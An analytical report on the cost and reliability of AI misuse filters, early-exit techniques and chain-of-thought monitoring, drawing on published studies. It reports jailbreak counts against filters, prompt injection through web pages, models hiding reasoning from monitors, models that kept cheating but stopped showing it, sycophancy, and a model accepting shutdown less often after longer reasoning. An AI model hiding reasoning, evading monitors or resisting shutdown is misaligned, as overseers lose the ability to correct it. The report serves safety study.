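In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage was a separate model that used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage's compute, C₂, is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, less than half of what running the second stage on everything would take. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of that reduction came from ordinary engineering, since the updated second-stage classifier used about three times less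 compute even without a cascade.

The first stage now accounted for 77% of the cost, so escalating less traffic wouldn't have helped much. Halving the escalated share, f, to 5% would have cut the total only from 0.43 to 0.38. Using a probe as the first stage makes that stage's cost, C₁, almost zero. In Anthropic's final system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, for a total of 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's cost.

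Multiplying the two reductions gives a factor of about 43, the source of the "40x" in Anthropic's paper. That factor is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the systems. Relative to the original pair of filters, the final system reduces cost by a factor of about 29. If those filters added 23.7% to serving cost, the final system would add about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

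| System | Computing, relative to the original pair | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost reduction is much better established than the gain in security. The final system's one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate in the table, but if it were as easy to break as the earlier cascade, testers would still have found only 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. Even the exchange classifier's advantage over the original pair is based on only two jailbreaks. The testing also changed, with new questions, higher rewards and different models behind the filters. It's fair to conclude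 that the filters got much cheaper without becoming noticeably easier to break. However, expert attackers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The 0.05% refusal rate in the last row comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in which the system scored real conversations without acting on them. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But a later build of the original design had already reached 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the cascade. The final system also flags slightly more traffic than the two before it.

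### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind published a similar design in the same month. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Its weighted error rate was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.2% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.7% for the smaller Flash-Lite. A cascade that used Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

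Long prompts were the hardest problem. A simple probe that averaged over the whole text missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, some close to a million tokens. The chosen probe, which scores each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest score, missed 3%. An existing type of probe also worked when trained on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

The error rate counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That makes sense for a service where attacks are very rare, but it obscures high miss rates on some kinds of attack. When a language model rewrote the attacks to disguise them, the chosen probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. In conversations that turned harmful over several messages, the probe missed 26% and Flash 14%. These figures matter more than the average over all kinds of prompt, because an attacker trying to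 get past the filter will use whatever disguise works.

Google has since put probes that detect cyber-misuse into public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues don't report whether the probes replaced a more expensive filter, so it isn't clear whether Google saved money.

### Did the cheaper version widen coverage?

Anthropic's filters cover more models than they did in May 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that September with ASL-3 protections, including the classifiers. CyberScoop quoted the company as saying it had halved false positives since Opus 4. The trial of the probe-based system, the cheapest version, didn't come until December, so that system can't have been the reason for this first expansion.

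By October 2026, Anthropic was using the filters even on Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model for high-volume work. Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have the same automated chemical and biological filters as the much larger Claude Opus 5, while Claude Opus 5.5 has broader ones (Anthropic, 2026). The filters began on one model and are now the company's default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes classifiers as part of the safeguards on its generally released models.

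Anthropic says it protects even Haiku 5.5 because it treats the model as able to significantly help someone with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and its policy calls for protections to match. Cost probably still mattered, because a filter's relative overhead depends on the size of the model it guards. An exchange classifier the size of Haiku, checking everything that a Haiku-sized model reads and writes, would roughly double the serving cost. If a probe screened the traffic first and escalated 5.5% of it to the classifier, the added cost would be only about 5.5%. Anthropic hasn't published the real overhead for Haiku 5.5, but it's hard to imagine the company doubling the cost of serving a cheap model when it could do the same job for about a twentieth of the added cost.

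Anthropic therefore seems to use filters because of its policy, while the savings made it practical to use them on cheap models. Even the cheapest filter adds slightly to the bill, so a developer with nothing to gain from preventing misuse has no financial reason to run one. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also use filters, and OpenAI runs a fast topic filter before its more expensive Safety Reasoner. But both companies also have written policies on dangerous capabilities, so we can't tell from them whether low cost would have been enough without a policy.

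Once filters are cheap to run, their main remaining drawback is that they refuse legitimate customers. In 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with cyberattack classifiers that it deliberately set to block more borderline requests than those on earlier models, including some harmless ones. When a biology request is blocked, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5, a capable model with less ability in biology, so the customer still gets an answer.

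### What the first stage misses

The second stage of a cascade never sees an attack that the first stage lets through. The share of attacks that the whole system catches is therefore

share caught = share escalated × share of those that the second stage catches

If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches about 90%. If the first stage escalates only 60% of a new kind of attack, the system can't catch more than 60%, however good the second stage is. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn about this limit, because an attacker needs to fool only the weaker filter.

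Anthropic tries to avoid missing attacks by setting the first stage to flag exchanges readily. The probe can raise many false alarms because escalation doesn't inconvenience the user. For its first cascade, the company set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its own testing. It also argues that activations are harder to manipulate than text. The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, and the system combines their scores when an exchange reaches the second stage. This combination let fewer jailbreaks through than either filter alone on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, but it can't help with an attack that the probe never flags.

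Developers may also be tempted to save more by escalating less traffic. Because the first stage is nearly free, the filter's cost is almost proportional to f, so escalating 2.75% of traffic instead of 5.5% would almost halve it. The overall bill would barely change and customer complaints might even decrease, but any attack that scored between the old and new thresholds would get through without a second check. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this. The saving would be under 1% of serving cost on a large model, which is a weak incentive, but the incentive would be stronger on a small model. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks. These can find some of what the live filters miss, but only after the user has received the answer.

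Even a cheap filter can be left off by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) covers a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logs that would have revealed the problem. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched these with another model. Its staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that hadn't come from its own teams or from deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

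## Can stopping a model's computation early make it cheaper and easier to oversee?

Even Anthropic's cheapest filter slightly raises serving costs. Early exit, which stops a computation before its usual end, can lower them. Researchers use the name for two techniques. Layer exit stops a forward pass before the last layer, once the next token is clear, and chain exit stops the chain of thought early, once the answer is clear.

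Layer exit reduces the computing per token, and chain exit reduces the number of tokens. They may have opposite effects on oversight, because people and monitoring models can read a chain of thought but can't easily read what happens inside the layers. Layer exit cuts some of that hidden computation and might push some reasoning into the text, while chain exit leaves less text to monitor.

### Why fewer layers might mean more readable reasoning

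Reading a model's chain of thought is a useful check if the model has to write down its reasoning to do anything difficult. Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*, worry that a model could avoid writing some of it down. An ordinary model runs every token through all its layers, even tokens that are easy to predict, such as the "-talk" in "walkie-talkie". Training also rewards the model for good predictions later in the text, so it can learn to use the layers an easy token doesn't need to prepare for those predictions. Earlier research found that models store information about tokens several positions ahead. This preparation doesn't appear in the text, so a model with harmful plans could do some of its planning in those layers without a reader seeing it.

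OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without a written chain of thought. Layer exit is an attempt to reduce that ability.

A simpler option would be a small model that reasons at length, since it can do less hidden computation. Karthik, Liza and colleagues, who wrote the layer-exit paper, rejected this in a forum post, *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*. They argue that bringing a small model up to the level of a larger one through reinforcement learning would take far more computing than training the larger model. Some steps, such as recalling a fact, are also more efficient inside a forward pass than in written reasoning. They wanted a model that could use all its layers for tokens that required them and would stop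 early on the rest.

### How the model learns to stop

The researchers added an exit head, a very small classifier, at every fifth layer of an existing model. Each head uses the model's internal values to compute a probability of stopping there, and the system randomly decides whether to stop according to that probability. If it stops, the internal values pass unchanged through the remaining layers to the final step, which converts them into next-token probabilities. The researchers also trained a small set of extra weights alongside the original ones, because they couldn't afford to retrain the whole model.

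Training has two stages. The first, calibration, teaches the model when it can stop without changing its output. The researchers ran the original model and worked out, for each layer, what it would have predicted if it had stopped there. They compared this with the full model's prediction using a measure called KL divergence, D, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They then turned each layer's divergence into a target probability of stopping, given that the model had got that far:

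s_k = 2 × (1 − σ(c × D_k)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The constant c, called the KL factor, sets how cautious the model is. When c is 1, the target is 100% for a layer that matches the full model exactly, 54% for a divergence of 1 and 9% for a divergence of 3. When c is 4, the target for a divergence of 1 is less than 4%.

To stop at layer k, the model must also have passed all the earlier exits, so the overall probability is

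p_k = s_k × (1 − s_1) × (1 − s_2) × … × (1 − s_(k−1))

Suppose a model has three exits with divergences of 3, 1 and 0.1. With c at 1, it should stop at them 9%, 49% and 40% of the time and run to the end in the other 2% of cases. For each token, the researchers drew an exit from these probabilities and trained the model to minimise

loss = D(new model, original model) − log(probability the new model gives to the drawn exit)

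The first term keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's, and the second teaches it where to stop.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning to make the model stop earlier than it otherwise would. The reward is

R = task reward − λ × average exit layer − β × D(new model, original model)

The model earns the task reward for correct answers. λ sets how much extra reward it gets for using fewer layers, and β limits how far it drifts from its original behaviour. A developer could raise λ for high-stakes work, where readable reasoning matters most, and lower it where accuracy matters more. They could get a similar effect after training by adding a constant to the exit heads' outputs, though the researchers haven't tried this.

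### Is the alignment tax negative?

Karthik and colleagues claim that stopping a model's computation early can make it both cheaper and easier to oversee. Running fewer layers per token takes less computation, so companies could adopt the method for efficiency and get better oversight as well. One reader of their post thought that changes like this might improve monitoring "basically for free".

The evidence so far comes from small tests. In the first, Pavlova and colleagues calibrated a 28-layer reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, without the reinforcement learning, and gave it 50 grade-school maths questions. GPT-5 scored the coherence of the model's output out of 10. The researchers defined the saving as the average share of layers skipped per token, so stopping at layer 21 of 28 saves 25% for that token. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, as explained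 below.

| KL factor | Coherence | Tokens that stopped early | Layers saved | Extra text that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 59% | 22.4% | 28.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 49% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 7.5 | 47% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 43% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 8.5 | 37% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Original model | 8.9 | 0% | 0% | – |

The 22.4% saving is useless because a model with a coherence of 1.1 writes nonsense. The researchers chose a KL factor of 1 as their standard setting, which saves 6.4% but still lowers coherence by 1.4 points. Nearly half the tokens stopped early at that setting, but most of these stopped at layers 20 to 25 and so skipped only a few layers.

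They also tried the reinforcement learning on a different model, Qwen3-4B, using questions about what characters in a story know and believe. Over five runs, average layer use fell from 98% to about 95%, while accuracy rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%. The method evidently didn't ruin the model's performance, but reinforcement learning on a task usually improves performance on it, so the higher accuracy is weak evidence that stopping early helped. The model had mostly learned to skip the last layers every time, plus a few more on easy tokens. Even the runs that cut the most left at least nine-tenths of the hidden computation in place.

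Neither test measured whether more of the reasoning had moved into the text. The researchers leave that for later work and warn that the model might learn to write filler, text that looks like reasoning but only gives it more forward passes, while it settles on the answer in its first few layers. A monitor would then have more to read and learn nothing from it. To check for this, they propose replacing parts of the chain of thought and seeing whether the answer changes. They also plan to run existing tests of how well monitors catch misbehaviour. Until there are results like these, layer exit is only a possible safety measure, and it is premature to claim a negative tax.

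### How much extra text cancels the saving?

The method is supposed to make models write more of their reasoning down, and extra text costs money. If layer exit saves a share s of the computing per token and the text grows by a share g, the total is unchanged when

(1 − s) × (1 + g) = 1, which gives g = s / (1 − s)

A 6.4% saving disappears if the text grows by about 6.8%, and the unusable 22.4% saving disappears with growth of about 29%. For a request with 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer, 6.8% is about 226 tokens, or a few extra sentences of reasoning per page. After reinforcement learning, the model uses 95% of its layers, so its saving disappears if the text grows by 5.3%.

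So the more reasoning the method pushes into text, the less likely it is to save money. It could still save money and make oversight easier if the text became more informative without getting much longer, and the tests don't rule that out. Customers would also notice the extra text before any saving, because providers charge by the token. Unless the provider lowered its price, a customer would pay 10% more for 10% more output, however few layers the model used to produce it.

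### Why a real service would save less

The break-even calculation assumes that skipping 6.4% of the layers saves 6.4% of the cost. In practice it saves less, partly because each layer processes a token using numbers, called keys and values, that it stored for earlier tokens. If a token stops at layer 20 of 28, the last eight layers store no keys and values for it, so they lack that data when they process later tokens.

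In *River-LLM*, Shen and Zou (2026) compare the usual ways of handling the values that are missing from later layers when a token stops early. A system can go back and compute them, which uses up much of the saving. It can hide the token from the later layers, which reduces accuracy, or let each token go no deeper than the one before, which rules out many early stops. Pavlova and colleagues instead approximate the missing values from the frozen internal state, which takes some computation but less than running the layers. On a small Llama model, Shen and Zou found that over half the tokens could stop early without changing the output, and that stopping each token at its best layer could in theory make the model 3.3 times faster, with a 6% drop in accuracy. The speed-up they measured with existing methods was marginal.

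The paper's own solution runs 1.5 to 2.2 times faster than the full model. A token that exits early goes through compressed copies of the remaining layers, which produce almost the same stored values as the originals. This is good engineering, but it probably defeats the purpose for oversight, because any hidden preparation for later tokens is likely to survive if the stored values barely change.

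Serving many customers at once limits the savings from stopping early, because all the requests in a batch share one fetch of the model's parameters from memory. The system avoids fetching a layer only if every request in the batch skips it. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports 25.4 milliseconds per step for Llama 2 70B with 16 requests and 28.1 with 47. Nearly three times as many tokens took only about 10% longer, because most of the time went on fetching parameters.

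If each of N requests exits early independently with probability p, they all exit together with probability p^N. Even at a 90% exit rate, all requests exit together in 19% of steps with 16 requests and 0.7% of steps with 47 requests. At the 47% exit rate of the small model above, 16 requests would all exit together about once in 176,000 steps. A model that always drops its last layers avoids this problem, but then the developer could delete those layers.

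Forcing the whole batch to follow the majority doesn't work either. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a 13-billion-parameter model trained for layer exit, its accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 43% to 13%. Their system, DREX, holds tokens that need the deeper layers until it can process several in one pass. In a simulation where 90% of tokens stopped after a quarter of the layers, it more than doubled the speed of a large model. Existing models lose a lot of quality when they stop that often. With real exits on news summaries, DREX still ran 1.6 to 1.9 times faster than normal, with a modest loss of quality.

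Newer models may also have fewer layers they can skip. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several models after giving the system information it wouldn't have in practice, namely how close each layer's output was to the final one. If a loss of up to five percentage points on grade-school maths was allowed, Llama 2 7B could skip 2.1% of its layers and the newer Qwen3-8B only 0.6%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B could skip 4.5%, so the decline isn't universal, and larger models could generally skip more. These models hadn't been trained to stop early, as models are in Pavlova and colleagues' second stage. Most of the saving would have to come from that training, since models can skip so few layers without it.

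### Stopping the chain of thought

Chain exit avoids most of these problems because tokens the model never writes need no stored values, and a request that finishes early makes room for another.

In a recent version, *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (March 2026) observe that reasoning models often reach their final answer and then keep rechecking it or trying other approaches. They used another model to search about 110,000 chains of thought for the point where the final answer first appeared as a result of the reasoning, rather than as a number that happened to match. This worked for about three-quarters of the chains. They then trained a probe to tell from the reasoning model's internal values whether that point had passed. The probe makes a prediction at every token, and when most of the last ten predictions are positive, the system ends the reasoning and the model writes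 its answer.

Stopping early shortened the chains of thought by 14% to 55% on average across four sets of maths, coding and science questions, with little loss of accuracy. On maths questions, the average time per response fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 43.4 to 18.8 seconds for one with 14 billion. These times are for one request at a time, so they don't show how much a busy service would save.

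The probe is larger than the linear probes in Anthropic's filters because it contains a full copy of the model's last layer. On the smaller model, it cut tokens per second by 10.8%, so each token took about 12% longer. If nearly all the output is reasoning, shortening the chain of reasoning by 55% would then save about 50% of the time, and shortening it by 14% would save about 4%. When Nagle and colleagues trained a probe only on coding problems and used it on science questions, the chains shrank by 4%. At the same overhead, the model would have taken about 8% longer than with no probe.

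Each model needs its own probe, as with Anthropic's. The task must also have an answer that the probe can recognise, which an essay or a long conversation may not. Occasionally the model's final answer differs from the one it had reached when the system cut it off. Nagle and colleagues warn of premature conclusions where mistakes are serious.

### What a monitor loses

TERMINATOR keeps the text that led to the answer and removes the text after it. Losing that later text may matter little to a monitor checking how the model got its answer, but it could matter more to one looking for doubts or second thoughts.

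Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, stop the chain even earlier. They trained probes to predict a model's final choice on multiple-choice questions and compared them with a second model that could read only the chain of thought. On questions that mostly tested recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, well before the second model could infer it from the text. When asked what people meant by "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe predicted its choice with over 90% confidence throughout. On harder science questions, the probe and the second model improved at more similar rates, which suggests that the probed model was working out the answer as it wrote.

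Boppana and colleagues then used the probes to stop the model's reasoning early. On the recall questions, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On the science questions, stopping at 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. Much of the reasoning this removes on easy questions gave a monitor little information about how the model chose its answer, so losing it may not matter much.

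Another of their examples is more worrying. The model was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, but it first applied the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the wrong answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step the model identified the difference between versions and corrected its answer. A system that stopped the model at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer and left no sign that the model was about to correct it. The probe would also be little help in spotting a harmful plan, because it predicts which option the model will choose, not why. Neither Boppana and colleagues nor Nagle and colleagues measured whether monitors catch less misbehaviour when reasoning is stopped early.

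### Which would a company choose?

A company that cared only about cost would try chain exit first, even though it removes readable text. TERMINATOR cut the time per response on maths questions by about 57%, while layer exit saves around 5% of the computing, before accounting for the difficulties of running a real service. Using both could be worse for oversight than using chain exit alone, if layer exit leaves the model less room to reason in its layers and chain exit cuts off the text where that reasoning was supposed to go. Karthik and colleagues note that labs often limit output length during reinforcement learning, which already pushes models to write less.

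Neither layer exit nor chain exit has clearly got beyond testing. Shen and Zou describe layer exit as "largely confined to the academic domain". The closest a large developer has come to using it is Ouro, a ByteDance model that runs each token through the same layers four times and has a trained gate for choosing an earlier pass. But according to Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, the released code runs all four passes before it picks one, so the gate saves no computation. Nagle et al. and Boppana et al. tested chain exit on openly available models, and neither group reports any commercial use. Developers may not feel much need for chain exit, because they can already shorten a model's reasoning by lowering its effort setting or by training it with a length penalty, which rewards shorter reasoning.

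## Is a model that reasons less safer or less safe?

Lower effort settings and length penalties save money, so companies have a reason to use them whether or not they help safety. Shorter reasoning could make the model behave better or worse, and could make it easier or harder for a monitor to tell what the model is doing.

### When longer reasoning makes behaviour worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. Some were trivial questions padded with irrelevant detail. In one, the model is told that somebody has an apple and an orange, and that there is a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and is asked how many fruits there are. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more the irrelevant numbers distracted them. OpenAI's models were less distracted, but tended to treat a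 simple question as the famous puzzle it resembled. When models had to predict students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning could lead them to rely less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on plausible but weaker ones.

The result most directly related to safety came from a questionnaire about being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown in about 60% of its answers without extended reasoning and 47% with a lot of it. The drop is worrying, but the test recorded only what the model wrote about a hypothetical shutdown, which is weak evidence of what it would do in a real one.

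Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, gave harmful requests to open reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1 family, and controlled how much the models reasoned. They forced the chain of thought to be empty, allowed only a very short one, or made the model continue past its normal stopping point. The empty chain gave the safest answers and was also the cheapest option, which looks like a negative alignment tax. However, forcing the model to reason for longer than usual also made it safer than its default, so the results don't show that less reasoning is always safer.

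### When longer reasoning helps

OpenAI found that longer reasoning can help a model resist attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much compute two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, used on the same tasks while under attack. In some tests, the attacker tried to make the model give a chosen wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. In others, the attacker planted instructions in a web page to make a browsing model do something its user hadn't asked for. Most attacks worked less often as the models reasoned more, and in many cases the success rate fell close to zero. OpenAI hadn't trained the models to resist these particular attacks.

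However, extra reasoning didn't reliably help with requests for harmful information when the rules were ambiguous about what was allowed, because an attacker could look for wording the rules didn't clearly cover. Attackers could also target the reasoning itself, by getting the model to reason less or to waste effort on something useless.

Reasoning seems to help when the model has something to check. A browsing model with a clear user instruction can compare the planted text with that instruction, and more tokens give it more chances to detect the conflict. The question about the apple and the orange leaves nothing to work out, so further reasoning mostly adds chances for error. A plainly harmful request is similar, because the model can often identify refusal as the right answer straight away. This is only a plausible reading of three studies that used different models and tasks.

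More recently, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small open models to reason more briefly and measured how far misleading cues changed their answers. In one test, the model advises a user whose opinions it can learn from a profile or work out from emails and browsing history, and a sycophantic model shifts its advice to match those opinions. Training changed the size of this shift by less than 3 percentage points in 22 of 26 comparisons, and in the other four the trained model was less sycophantic.

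The second test used medical exam questions with an added sentence claiming that most colleagues, or most diagnoses, favoured a particular wrong answer. Several of the trained models became easier to mislead. The sentence about common diagnoses raised Olmo3-7B's chance of giving the wrong answer by 25 percentage points before length training, and by 39 points after one kind of length training. Rejecting a false clinical hint means working through the case, so it makes sense that a model trained to write less would do worse. But brevity can't be the whole explanation, because Olmo3-7B was also easier to mislead when its prompt allowed a fairly generous number of tokens.

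So a developer can't assume that cutting reasoning will make a model behave better. Less reasoning may help with requests the model should refuse at once, but it is likely to hurt when the model is under attack or has to check a claim.

### What a monitor can learn from the reasoning

In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations of monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning or actions. The full paper is *Monitoring Monitorability*, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises it. The evaluations cover 24 task environments and are of three kinds.

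An intervention test changes the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether a monitor can identify from the chain of thought why the answer changed. A process test uses a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and checks whether the monitor can identify which solution the model used. An outcome-property test checks whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

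The score for each test, called g-mean², is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

Intervention tests need a correction, because a model may give the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose it gives that answer 60% of the time with the hint and 20% without. The hint then explains at least 40 of every 60 hinted answers, or 67%, and a monitor can't fairly be expected to flag more than that. If it flags 50%, its true positive rate counts as 50/67, or 75%. If it also leaves unflagged 93% of the cases it shouldn't flag, its score is 0.75 × 0.93, or about 0.70.

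OpenAI found that in almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions and answers. It also found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. The one conspicuous failure was on Scruples, a set of ethical judgments that OpenAI used to test for sycophancy, where monitors could rarely tell from the reasoning that the model was going along with the user.

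Longer reasoning also costs more to monitor. If the 8-billion-parameter filter in the first worked example also read the main model's 3,000 tokens of reasoning, its overhead would rise from 3.5% to about 11%. A company that monitors chains of thought therefore saves on both the main model and the monitor by shortening them.

OpenAI also tested asking the model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything sketchy, and giving the monitor the reasoning that the model wrote in response. This helped most when the model had originally reasoned at low effort. Giving the monitor only the model's reply to the question helped less, so the reasoning revealed more than the reply did. A developer could run a model cheaply by default and pay for follow-up questions only in suspicious cases, much as a classifier cascade does. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

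### Two meanings of "monitorability tax"

The OpenAI researchers also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding. They ran each model at several effort settings and compared models of similar ability. A small model at high effort could roughly match a large model at low effort, and the small model's reasoning was easier to monitor. One possible reason is that a larger model does more computing per token, so it can work out more without writing it down.

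OpenAI calls the price of making this swap a monitorability tax. It mostly means the extra computing at serving time, though the summary also uses the term for the small loss of ability that remains. Using two operations per parameter, the computing part is

tax = (tokens × parameters for the small model) / (tokens × parameters for the large model) − 1

A hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model would use about 252 trillion operations to read a 1,000-token prompt, reason for 500 tokens and write a 300-token answer. A 14-billion-parameter model could process five times as many tokens with the same amount of computing, which would leave it 7,700 tokens for reasoning. If it needed 10,700 to do as well, it would use 336 trillion operations, 33% more than the larger model. If it took a fifth as long to write each token, the customer would still wait nearly three times as long, because it would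 have to write 11,000 tokens instead of 800. OpenAI's comparison leaves out waiting time, and the company trained each model only once, so chance may have affected some of the differences.

The term "monitorability tax" had a different meaning when OpenAI introduced it in March 2025. It referred to the capability or good behavior that developers give up by not training on a model's chain of thought. In the company's paper *CoT Monitoring*, researchers used a monitor's verdict on the chain of thought as part of the training reward. A little of this training made the models more capable and reduced cheating, but with too much, they kept cheating and stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Because it is hard to tell when that has happened, *CoT Monitoring* suggests that developers may have to forgo this training and accept a model that is less capable or less well behaved.

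Of the two taxes, only the 2025 swap to a smaller model raises serving costs, and it does so on every query. A developer that leaves the reasoning alone instead gives up an easy way to make a model look better on tests, including safety tests. Neither paper's definition quite covers a developer that could save money by training the model to reason more briefly but holds back because it wants a readable record. How much that developer gains by holding back depends on how length penalties affect the reasoning.

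### How length penalties work

A length penalty changes how the model learns to write during training, whereas a method such as TERMINATOR cuts off text the model would otherwise have written. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three versions of the length penalty. In the formulas below, "correct" is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong.

ThinkPrune sets a maximum length, L, and cuts off anything longer before grading it:

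reward = 1 if the text contains a correct answer within the first L tokens, otherwise 0

A model that already finishes within the limit gains nothing by being briefer.

L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction:

reward = correct − α × |target length − actual length|

If α is 0.0003 and the target is 1,000 tokens, a correct response of 2,000 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The target varies during training, so the user can choose a token budget afterwards. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

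The group length penalty, which the developers of the Chinese model Kimi k1.5 described in 2025, compares several responses to the same question. Each one gets a length score

λ = 0.5 − (its length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

and a correct response earns 1 + β × λ, where β sets how much length matters. If three correct responses are 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long, their length scores are 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5. With β at 1, they earn 1.5, 1.25 and 0.5. A wrong response can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short, which stops the model from learning to give up quickly. This penalty never stops pushing, because some response in the group is always the longest, however short they have all become.

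### Does shorter reasoning still explain the answer?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues first measured faithfulness, or how well a chain of thought reflects what determines the model's answer. Nobody can observe that directly, so they tested whether the reasoning helps an outsider predict what the model will do next. Another model sees the original question, the answer and sometimes the chain of thought, and has to guess how the first model will answer a similar question. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the chain of thought provides:

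faithfulness = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (100% − accuracy without it)

For Olmo3-7B before training, the predictors were right 64.2% of the time without the reasoning and 77.9% with it. The reasoning therefore raised their accuracy by 13.7 of a possible 35.8 points, a score of 38.4%. The table gives the scores after each kind of training, averaged over seven tasks such as predicting a patient's diagnosis or a person's income.

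| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| Group length penalty | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but the length of the reasoning was a poor predictor of faithfulness. The group length penalty cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, and its faithfulness score rose. Olmo3-7B had its lowest score with the largest of the three L1 budgets.

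After training, the models were mostly less consistent, meaning that their answers varied more when Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked the same question ten times. An observer can't predict a model's answer if it keeps changing. Changes in consistency had a correlation of 0.87 with changes in faithfulness, compared with 0.46 for changes in length.

The clearest case is a task in which Olmo3-7B predicts diabetes from patient records. Before L1 training, it answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning cited glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a 1,000-token budget, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its reasoning still cited glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer reliably matched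 that reasoning. Faithfulness on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

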